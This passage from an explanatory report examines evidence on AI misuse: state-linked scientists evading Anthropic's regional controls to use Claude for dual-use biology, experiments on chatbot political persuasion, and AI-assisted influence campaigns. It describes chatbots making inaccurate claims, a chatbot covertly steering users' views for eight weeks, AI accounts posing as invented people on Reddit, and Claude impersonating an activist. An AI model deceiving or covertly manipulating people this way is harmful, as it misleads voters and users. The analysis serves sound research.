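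### What Anthropic does not assert

Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that "state actors of concern" are linked to significant research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and that they routinely evade its controls to use Claude for that research. It says it is not claiming that any of the scientists intended harm, and that the cases are not evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat.

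The company also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harmful use. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say how many did, so readers can't work out what share was worrying. The search covered only institutions Anthropic already regarded as adversarial, so it is weak evidence about biologists who use Claude elsewhere.

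### What the headlines said

Salon and Engadget both presented the scientists as weapons researchers in their headlines, *Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons* (2026) and *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, which Anthropic did not do. Engadget's article also describes five cases of models "being used to develop biological weapons".

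Other outlets hedged, with mixed success. Volz's *New York Times* article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, explained the uncertainty well but referred to "several potential plots", which suggests a plan to hurt people. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported on CNN that the sweep had found about 35 research efforts "with potentially concerning activity", when most were ordinary science. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* was clearer, stating that Anthropic was not alleging any intent to cause harm. NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported that the company had found no concrete instance of a scientist with nefarious purposes.

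The word "blocked" in the headlines also misled readers. Anthropic banned the accounts, but usually after Claude had helped. One of its strongest models had written a full research proposal, and the company's filters had let most of the toxin work through.

Anthropic is partly to blame, because it titled the chapter "Detecting and countering biological misuse of AI" and explained only in the text that it could not tell whether the research was harmful.

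### What biosecurity specialists made of the cases

Two former US officials who read the report before publication were the most alarmed. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases supported concerns that "bad actors" were covertly trying to use AI to build pathogens.

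Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, disagreed. He told Gounder that nobody could tell from the report how, if at all, the research was related to a state weapons programme. The pathogens already cause disease in parts of the world, so there are good reasons to study them. He does not think a military institute is suspicious in itself, since the US military also funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops.

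Koblentz is more convincing on what the report can establish. Weber may have good reason to believe that some of these countries have weapons programmes, but that doesn't show that these particular scientists work for one. To judge that, Koblentz would want a researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country has an active programme. Outsiders can't check any of this without the names, which Anthropic withheld.

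The scientists' disguises are weaker evidence of a weapons programme than they seem. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of such a programme, but says the scientists may just have wanted the best tools for their careers. An anonymous specialist similarly told Gounder that the cases are consistent with legitimate researchers wanting the help their American and European colleagues already have.

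Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 in 100 biologists who use Claude from a blocked country works on weapons. All 100 have to hide their location, so knowing that someone hid theirs leaves the probability that they work on weapons at 1%. Asking for vague descriptions in a progress report, as the researcher in the toxin case did, could be more informative. If half of the weapons researchers and 5% of the others did this, the probability for someone who did would be about 9%. That might justify an investigation, but the person would still probably be innocent.

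Anthropic did not need to establish whether the users were developing weapons before it banned them, because they had broken its regional rules. The company can also reasonably close an account on less proof than an outsider should have before calling someone a weapons developer.

### Whether anyone can check

Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* quotes an unnamed X user who complained that the report was "more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is largely right for the biology chapter. Microsoft had independently seen the attacks on hotel networks in the Russian espionage case, but the biology cases have no similar outside confirmation because the evidence consists mainly of private chats and account records.

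Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya case with governments and the affected AI companies, so some recipients may be able to check parts of the case. Weber and Monarez reviewed the report, but that doesn't mean they examined the chats.

Anthropic also has its own interests. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and Combs mentions accusations that AI companies create panic to show off how powerful their models are. The details don't fit that motive well, since a company trying to advertise its models would be unlikely to describe their help as clerical or report that a banned customer had returned within days. A more relevant interest is that Anthropic already offers its most capable biology tools only to approved users, and it uses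 the cases to argue for that arrangement.

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them, but called it bad news that these efforts were voluntary. Because disclosure is voluntary, other AI companies may have seen similar cases and not reported them, so Anthropic's five cases can't show how common this kind of use is.

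### Why a biology incident is hard to define

When someone breaks into a company's network, the company is a victim whatever the intruder wanted. It did not give permission, its records may show the intrusion, and it can confirm that data is missing. Investigators may argue about who did it or how much AI helped, but they can usually agree that there was a break-in.

Much biological research is dual-use, meaning the same work can serve good or harmful ends. A scientist who learns how a virus evades the immune system could use that to make a vaccine or a weapon. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) summarises the Biological Weapons Convention as barring countries from making, obtaining, stockpiling or using biological weapons. Peaceful work on the same organisms is legal. The difference often lies in the purpose, which a chat may not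 reveal.

The scientists may not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. The company also argues that skilled attackers will make their requests look innocent, so those who openly state a wish to do harm are usually amateurs. This is plausible, but it makes suspicion very hard to disprove, because anything innocent a scientist writes to Claude could be a disguise.

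The number of incidents in Anthropic's chapter therefore depends almost entirely on the definition:

| What counts as an incident | Number in the biology chapter |
|---|---|
| Someone came to harm | 0 reported |
| The user meant to cause harm | 0 established |
| The work could support weapons development, in Anthropic's judgement | 5 |
| An adversarial state institution had a link to the research | About 35 in 30 days |

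None of the five clearly meets the definition used for the cyber cases, which covers harm and attempts to do harm. A count based on the last row would consist mostly of ordinary science. Cyber figures also vary with the definition, as the confusion between targeted and breached organisations showed, but some of the cyber cases involve confirmed thefts.

### Plots known to the security services

Terrorist plots should be easier to classify than state-funded research. Police who arrest a suspect may find threats, a list of targets or a manifesto, and a court can then examine what the person intended. If the suspect had also asked a chatbot for help, this evidence would make the purpose of the questions much clearer than in Anthropic's cases.

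Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, said in his annual speech on 13 October 2026 that the agency had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports this but does not connect these people with biology. McCallum's greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, but CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports him as saying that AI's potential to help make such weapons had not yet been realised.

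McCallum's statement deserves some weight. MI5 is well placed to hear of such a plot in Britain, and he was announcing a new centre to assess threats from AI, so he had good reason to mention a clear example. But he may not have been free to do so. In the same speech, he refused to give details of a suspected plot against an airbase because the investigation was still going on.

McCallum's statement is also consistent with failed attempts. Someone could have asked a chatbot how to make a toxin, made no progress and been arrested, and it would still be true that nobody had realised AI's potential to help make a destructive weapon. Such a case might appear only in the records of a local court, in Britain or elsewhere, so one country's security chief couldn't rule it out in a speech.

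The claim that biology has no incident record therefore needs qualifying. It still fits what Anthropic and McCallum have disclosed in the sense that neither has publicly described a confirmed case in which AI helped someone cause biological harm. Whether anyone has tried and failed is less clear, and finding out would require searching police and court records in many countries. But the evidence no longer comes only from tests. Anthropic has documented scientists covertly using its models for research that could be dangerous, though nobody outside the company can yet say whether any of it was meant to be dangerous.

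## Experiments on political persuasion by chatbots

Persuasion is much easier to test than biological risk. A conversation with a chatbot about tax or immigration takes about ten minutes, does little harm to the participant and produces an immediate result. Active Site needed eight weeks to observe 153 novices in its laboratory, whereas a single persuasion study can include tens of thousands of people. The persuasion estimates are therefore precise, but most come from survey experiments rather than field experiments.

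### Two large studies from December 2025

Two studies that share some authors came out together in December 2025. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, was the larger one. It was published in *Science* and included 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 models, and then rated the statements again. The model argued for one side of a political issue, and the study covered 707 issues in total. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

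On average, the conversations moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with the control group. People who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

Conversation also persuaded people more than a written message did. People who talked to GPT-4o moved about 9 points, while those who read a 200-word message by the same model moved 6.1. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but it was a smaller study and could more easily have missed a difference of 3 points.

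The other study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*), dealt with candidates in real elections. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that supported one candidate or the other, then compared the two groups. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

The American experiment took place two months before the 2024 presidential election and had more than 2,300 participants. According to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), the chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The one that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants), opposition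 voters moved by about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they already had firm opinions of two very famous candidates.

News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about one in 25 participants in the United States changed their stated voting intention, compared with one in ten in Canada and Poland. About a third of the American effect remained after a month.

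The 3.9-point shift is roughly four times the effect of political adverts that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. But *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the conversations lasted about six minutes. Few voters would give an advert that much attention, and a campaign can show adverts to people who would never agree to debate a chatbot.

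### Why facts persuade, and why many were wrong

The *Science* study also tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Larger models were more persuasive, but Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing adds only about 1.6 points. The training that follows can matter more. OpenAI trained two versions of GPT-4o, both the same size, differently at this later stage, and their persuasiveness differed by 3.5 points.

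The researchers also built a second model that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind the most, and the chatbot sent that reply. This added 2.3 points for open models and much less for the leading commercial ones. With this method, a small open model was about as persuasive as GPT-4o had been in August 2024. A determined campaign can tune an open model itself, so a company can do little to keep persuasive AI away from it.

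Adapting the arguments to each person had little effect, although many people fear that campaigns will use AI to exploit individual voters' psychology. Giving the model details such as a participant's age, party and reasons for their opinion added less than half a point on average. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked much better, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less effective than facts. Lin and colleagues similarly found that chatbots became far less persuasive when they could not use facts.

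Many of these facts were wrong. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, judged 81% of the claims in the *Science* study to be accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would raise the average shift to 15.9 points. The chatbot would then make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is almost seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

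The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. David Rand, an author of both studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." He suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones. In one test, the researchers told a model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from comparing all the conditions in the study. Those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims.

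In all three countries in the *Nature* study, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, so they would have misinformed voters more.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

Participants in both studies had agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion without users' consent on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to the author of a reply that changes their view or seriously challenges it.

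Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* says the researchers posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts after checking each comment for harmful content. Some accounts had invented identities, including a male rape victim, a domestic violence counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. Another AI system searched users' profiles so that the replies could appeal to each person.

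The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments. The best-known result is that the AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than human ones, as stated in the headline of PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*.

This figure is hard to interpret. People who post on r/changemyview have asked for counterarguments, so they are probably easier to persuade than most voters. The human comments came from ordinary users, many of whom may have spent only a minute or two on a reply. The AI accounts could also invent personal experiences to suit the argument, which an honest person can't do, so part of their advantage may have come from lying about who was speaking.

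The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it was over, and the moderators announced it to their users in April 2025. Reddit's chief lawyer called it "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university said the results would not be published. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning.

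The researchers had argued that asking for consent beforehand was impractical. It would certainly have changed the experiment, since people who know that some replies come from an AI may read all of them more suspiciously. But the deception damaged the researchers' reputation and left them without a published paper, so outsiders have little basis for relying on the claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive.

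### Contests with human persuaders

A campaign without AI can still send people to talk to voters, so the uplift from AI depends on how persuasive those people are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, again in text conversations about British policy. The strongest were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

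The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Random members of the public moved them by 4.7 points. The researchers estimated the ability of 275 individual persuaders, and none of the estimates was above the AI's average.

The debaters then trained for eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their own past conversations. Their score rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

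The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the trained debaters. This is good evidence about text messages and online chats, but weaker evidence about doorstep conversations, where the AI could not deliver so many facts so quickly.

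Cost may matter more to a campaign than the extra 4.6 points. Professional canvassers in the same study earned £140 an hour, and each can talk to only a few people in that time.

### From reported attitudes to votes

A person who moves from 30 to 40 on a 100-point scale has changed their attitude but may still vote as before. Some participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. Even a sincere change of mind can affect a person's vote only if it lasts through weeks of news and opposing arguments until polling day, and the person then votes.

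Two studies from 2026 measured actions as well as attitudes. In the contest with human persuaders, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

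The strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for increasing support for the petition and the worst for getting people to sign it. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing (r = 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other).

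These correlations are very uncertain because they compare only 15 conditions in the first experiment and eight in the second. With eight conditions, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong link is still possible. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A campaign might gain more from using AI to persuade its supporters to vote than from using it to argue with its opponents.

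Voting takes more effort than signing a petition a few minutes after a conversation about it. Ash, Galletta and Opocher came closest to testing effects on voting with BallotBot, a chatbot they tried on California voters around the November 2024 referendums. Some participants could ask BallotBot questions, while others used an ordinary online voter guide. BallotBot helped people answer detailed questions about the proposals, but it had no clear effect on whether or how they said they had voted. Because it was designed to inform people, the result is weak evidence about chatbots that take sides.

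Results can be more encouraging when people report their intentions. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a similar experiment with 2,474 people in California and Texas. Those who used an AI voter guide said they were more likely to vote. The two experiments used different guides, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Stated intentions also tend to overstate turnout, because many people who intend to vote never do.

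No published experiment seems to have checked the effect of a persuasive chatbot against official voting records. In the United States, these records show whether a person voted but not for whom. To measure vote choice, researchers could randomly select whole neighbourhoods to receive a campaign's AI messages and compare their polling station results with those of other neighbourhoods. They would need a campaign's cooperation and many neighbourhoods, because the effect might be small.

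### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the newest and most realistic experiment so far, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

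For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against one group's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, as in a survey experiment.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of secret persuasion | One open conversation |
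|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points (95% interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the secret persuasion, partly because few people encountered the secret persuasion. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the group. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to encourage conversations where it might come up, which raised the figure to 60% by the end of the experiment. They had chosen basic income because it would come up often, as economic problems featured in 1.8% of conversations, compared with 0.04% for abortion.

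But low exposure explains only part of the difference. Being in the secret group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If these people had been persuaded as much as those in the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations (0.36 × 0.51), but it was less than a fifth of that.

Some of the effect may have faded before the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. In an earlier test on the same platform, about 60% of a change in people's views on social media remained after three weeks. If the effect on basic income had faded at the same rate, 0.18 would have become about 0.11, still three times the actual result. The passing mentions were probably also much less persuasive than a proper argument. In a typical conversation where the secret chatbot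 raised basic income, it wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Users in the secret group also became slightly more suspicious. They were more likely to say the chatbot seemed biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed users harder might change more minds, but it would risk losing customers and being found out.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Their experiment supports this for cases where a company quietly changes a chatbot's instructions. It tested only one issue, and the chatbot was deliberately restrained and had no special training in persuasion. But the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, which gave the chatbot more opportunities to persuade them than it would normally have.

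### From one conversation to an electorate

The effect on a whole electorate depends on how far the chatbot moves each person it talks to, what share of voters it reaches, and how much of the effect is left on polling day. Suppose the shift is 4 points, roughly the larger of the two American results, 2% of voters talk to the chatbot, and a third of the effect lasts. The average opinion then moves by

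4 × 0.02 × ⅓ ≈ 0.03 points.

This is tiny on a 100-point scale, but each of the three figures could be higher.

| Assumption | Shift in points | Voters reached | Effect left | Average movement in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 2% | A third | 0.03 |
| Shift as large as in Canada and Poland | 10 | 2% | A third | 0.07 |
| All conversations just before polling day | 4 | 2% | All | 0.08 |
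| More voters reached | 4 | 15% | A third | 0.20 |
| All three changes | 10 | 15% | All | 1.50 |

The share of voters that chatbots would reach is less certain than how much they shift people's views or how long the shift lasts. Large experiments have measured the shift, and two have followed participants for a month. Reach depends on how many voters would choose to talk to a partisan chatbot, and studies that pay people to take part can't measure that.

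The 15% in the table comes from a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters that caucusai helped to design (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, caucusai, 2026). It is the share who planned to get political information from chatbots. Most of them presumably meant ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT, which are not supposed to campaign for anyone, so far fewer may end up talking to a chatbot that takes sides.

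Records of what people discuss with chatbots suggest a much lower figure. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%. But these are shares of conversations, not of people. At a rate of 0.5%, someone who has 200 conversations in the months before an election would talk about it once.

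Campaigns can also start the conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that AI agents working for American campaigns can hold thousands of text conversations in a day. At 3,000 a day with different people, a campaign would reach 90,000 voters in a month, or 2% of an electorate of 4.5 million. Many would probably stop replying long before the six minutes in the *Nature* study. A campaign could easily measure this by recording how many people reply and for how long.

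Even the original example could matter in an extremely close election. If 4 in 100 of the people reached changed their vote, instead of moving 4 points on a scale, the same calculation would give about 27 changed votes per 100,000 voters. That would be about 1,600 votes in Florida, which decided the 2000 presidential election by 537 votes out of almost 6 million. But a rival campaign with its own chatbot could cancel out much of the effect.

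The estimated effect is larger for a company that owns a popular assistant. About half of American adults use chatbots (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Suppose one company serves half of these people, and its users make up a quarter of voters. The shift of 1 percentage point in the eight-week experiment is an average that already includes participants who never heard the argument. Spread over the whole electorate, it would become 0.25 points, about nine times the result in the original example. This figure is very uncertain because the experiment could not rule out a true shift of zero. Still, a small effect per user could matter if one company has enough users.

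### Alarming effects or limited attention

People who find the experiments alarming point to the size of the effects and the low cost of producing them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* warns that political contests could come to depend on who has access to the most powerful AI, rather than who has the better case or the more talented advocates. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the two studies of December 2025, Argyle is more concerned about misinformation. Her concern applies even if chatbots change no election result, because a person can come to believe several false claims without changing their vote.

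Others think exposure and attention limit chatbots' influence. Rand, who helped to find the large effects, also says chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them, which the *Science* study calls "a critical bottleneck". The two groups therefore agree on most of the evidence and disagree mainly about how many people will talk politics with an AI in future.

The second view fits the present evidence better for a campaign that has to start conversations with strangers. Most experiments also leave out warnings about AI persuasion, which real voters may hear. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a short warning before the conversation reduced the AI's effect by nearly half.

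A campaign that wants its own supporters to act has less trouble getting their attention, because they are more willing to reply to its messages. In the petition experiments, the effects on behaviour were largest among people who already agreed. The studies of attitudes would largely miss this use of AI, since supporters have little need to change their minds.

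## AI-assisted influence campaigns

Covert campaigns to shift public opinion existed long before chatbots, and governments, political groups and private firms now use AI to help run them. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which can see what the operators ask their models to write but not who later reads it. Anthropic says it cannot see a campaign directly once the material is published. After that, it relies on public posts, journalists and data from other companies.

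### Campaigns that used Claude

The influence chapter of Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine operations. Like the cyber cases, they are the most notable ones the company found, not a typical sample.

In one campaign, a French advertising agency called LKM Company used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalists' work, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. Each site had fictional reporters and a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts posted comments. Anthropic thinks the agency was selling influence to clients but could not confirm who the clients were.

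The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic examined got little visible response. The company says it stopped the operation before the network could build a real audience. But the sites were already publishing in September 2025, and the report covers operations Anthropic disrupted from December onwards, so the network probably had at least two or three months to find readers.

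A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write pro-Russian and anti-French material that Radio Lengo Songo broadcast every day. Local news outlets and Telegram channels also carried it. Claude also drafted contracts that required the station's staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia, and recommended which employees to fire. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, a successor to the influence arm of the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner. Anthropic did not estimate how many people listened.

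Another case is the closest of the nine to the persuasion experiments because it involved live conversations. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and discuss politics with his contacts in his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that an AI was involved. The company does not report whether the conversations changed anyone's mind.

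### Campaigns that used ChatGPT

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America that spread further than any other the company had disrupted. The operators apparently used an invented person named Mia Clark to control a research platform called the Social Research Center. The platform's local employees produced much of its published material themselves and seem not to have known that they worked for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

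AI played a small part in this campaign. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it for campaign material. They did use it for some forged documents and scripts for fake recordings. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) describes a clip released during protests in Bolivia, in which a supposed water company employee said the government was about to cut off the supply to La Paz, which the government denied.

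The operators also claimed to have sent Peruvian schools a fake official email telling them to hold events that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. But OpenAI warns that the operators took credit for other events they had nothing to do with, presumably to impress their superiors.

The same OpenAI report covers an Iranian campaign that invented seven journalists. Its operators used ChatGPT to improve the journalists' articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to draft emails offering the articles to editors. About a dozen real outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though far fewer people may have read any given article. The operators also posted batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

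Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had exposed operators who promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community based in Israel. ChatGPT wrote social media posts that linked to the institute's website, but it didn't write the articles on the site. OpenAI checked 36 articles credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The posts typically got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

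### How analysts grade reach

Both companies grade campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo published in 2020. *The Breakout Scale* defines six categories, based on how far a campaign's material spreads. In Category 1, the material stays in one community on one platform. In Category 2, it reaches several platforms or several communities, but not both. In Category 3, it reaches several communities on several platforms. A campaign enters Category 4 when mainstream media pick up its material, and Category 5 when prominent people such as politicians or celebrities amplify it. Category 6 is for campaigns that lead to a policy response or other concrete action, or that call for violence.

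| Campaign | What the AI did | Known output or reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency | Wrote and rewrote news articles | 8,913 articles, little response | 2 |
| Radio in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts and managed staff | Daily broadcasts, number of listeners unknown | 4 |
| Iranian opposition group | Impersonated an activist in conversations, among other tasks | Spread through the group's own media | 2 |
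| Russian front in Latin America | Wrote internal reports and some fakes | Press stories and official denials | 5 |
| Invented Iranian journalists | Improved articles and wrote to editors | Almost 100 articles in real outlets | 4 |
| International Burke Institute | Wrote social media posts | Few views per post, larger Telegram channels | Low 3 |

Most graded campaigns scored lower than the most successful ones described here. Anthropic graded eight of its nine cases, and only the radio operation was above Category 3. OpenAI assigned Category 1 to an apparently China-linked campaign that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. None of the first five operations OpenAI reported, in May 2024, scored above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The higher grades in 2026 don't show that campaigns in general are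 becoming more successful, because the companies choose which ones to publish.

The Breakout Scale measures spread rather than persuasion. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents this as an advantage, because analysts can use the scale without measuring changes in people's behaviour. They can often find out within days whether a newspaper repeated a false story, but they would need a survey to find out whether its readers believed it.

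But a higher grade doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. The Iranian articles got a 4 because real outlets published them, even though many drew few comments or reactions. The Burke Institute operation got a low 3 despite having Telegram channels with more than 10,000 followers. Radio Lengo Songo's grade is hard to compare with either, because Wagner had created and funded the station, so the operator didn't have to fool an independent editor to get on air.

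Johnson points out that denials can also be a sign of wide reach. But someone in La Paz who first heard about the water clip from the government's denial learned at the same time that it was fake. That person counts towards the campaign's reach even though they may never have believed the claim.

View counts can overstate an influence campaign's reach because operators can fake views. A Turkish technology company used Claude to build a platform with about a thousand fake accounts for manipulating elections in Malaysia. Anthropic saw a request for one million artificial views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. The platform's own records showed millions of views for a senior official, but Anthropic could not verify them.

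The scale also measures private persuasion poorly. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits campaigns that try to go viral but has limits for those that don't depend on wide exposure. An AI campaign that changed the minds of 30 well-chosen officials in private conversations could matter a great deal and still get a low grade.

### What AI added to the campaigns

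The campaigns with the most AI-written material did not spread furthest. The French agency could produce thousands of articles but had few real readers, while the Russian front in Latin America had local staff and got its stories into the press. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert campaigns in two and a half years, and it finds that campaigns placing material in real media tend to reach further than those relying on fake accounts. This suggests that writing rarely limited the weaker campaigns' reach.

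The Iranian case is a partial exception, because good writing helped the operators get published in real media. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped them produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He is probably right, but nobody knows how many articles the outlets would have accepted without AI. OpenAI says both campaigns it exposed in October closely resembled complex operations from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

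Reach may also be low partly because the companies ban some operators early, stopping campaigns that would otherwise have found an audience.

### The Slovak election of 2023

Elections are a more direct test of whether AI-made material changes political outcomes. Most famously, people have blamed it for the result of Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023. Two days before the vote, a fake audio clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with the journalist Monika Tódová. Both quickly denied it was real. The timing was especially awkward because Slovak law restricts media coverage of an election just before the vote.

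Šimečka had been leading in the polls but lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military support for Ukraine. Commentators began to call the election "the first swung by deepfakes", but *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024) finds that description too simple.

Investigators could partly trace how the clip spread. It started on Telegram, according to the International Press Institute's *Deepfake audio of Dennik N journalist offers worrying example of AI abuse*, which says that the original source is almost impossible to identify with certainty. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reports that the clip then circulated on social networks and in chain emails, and that tens of thousands of people heard it.

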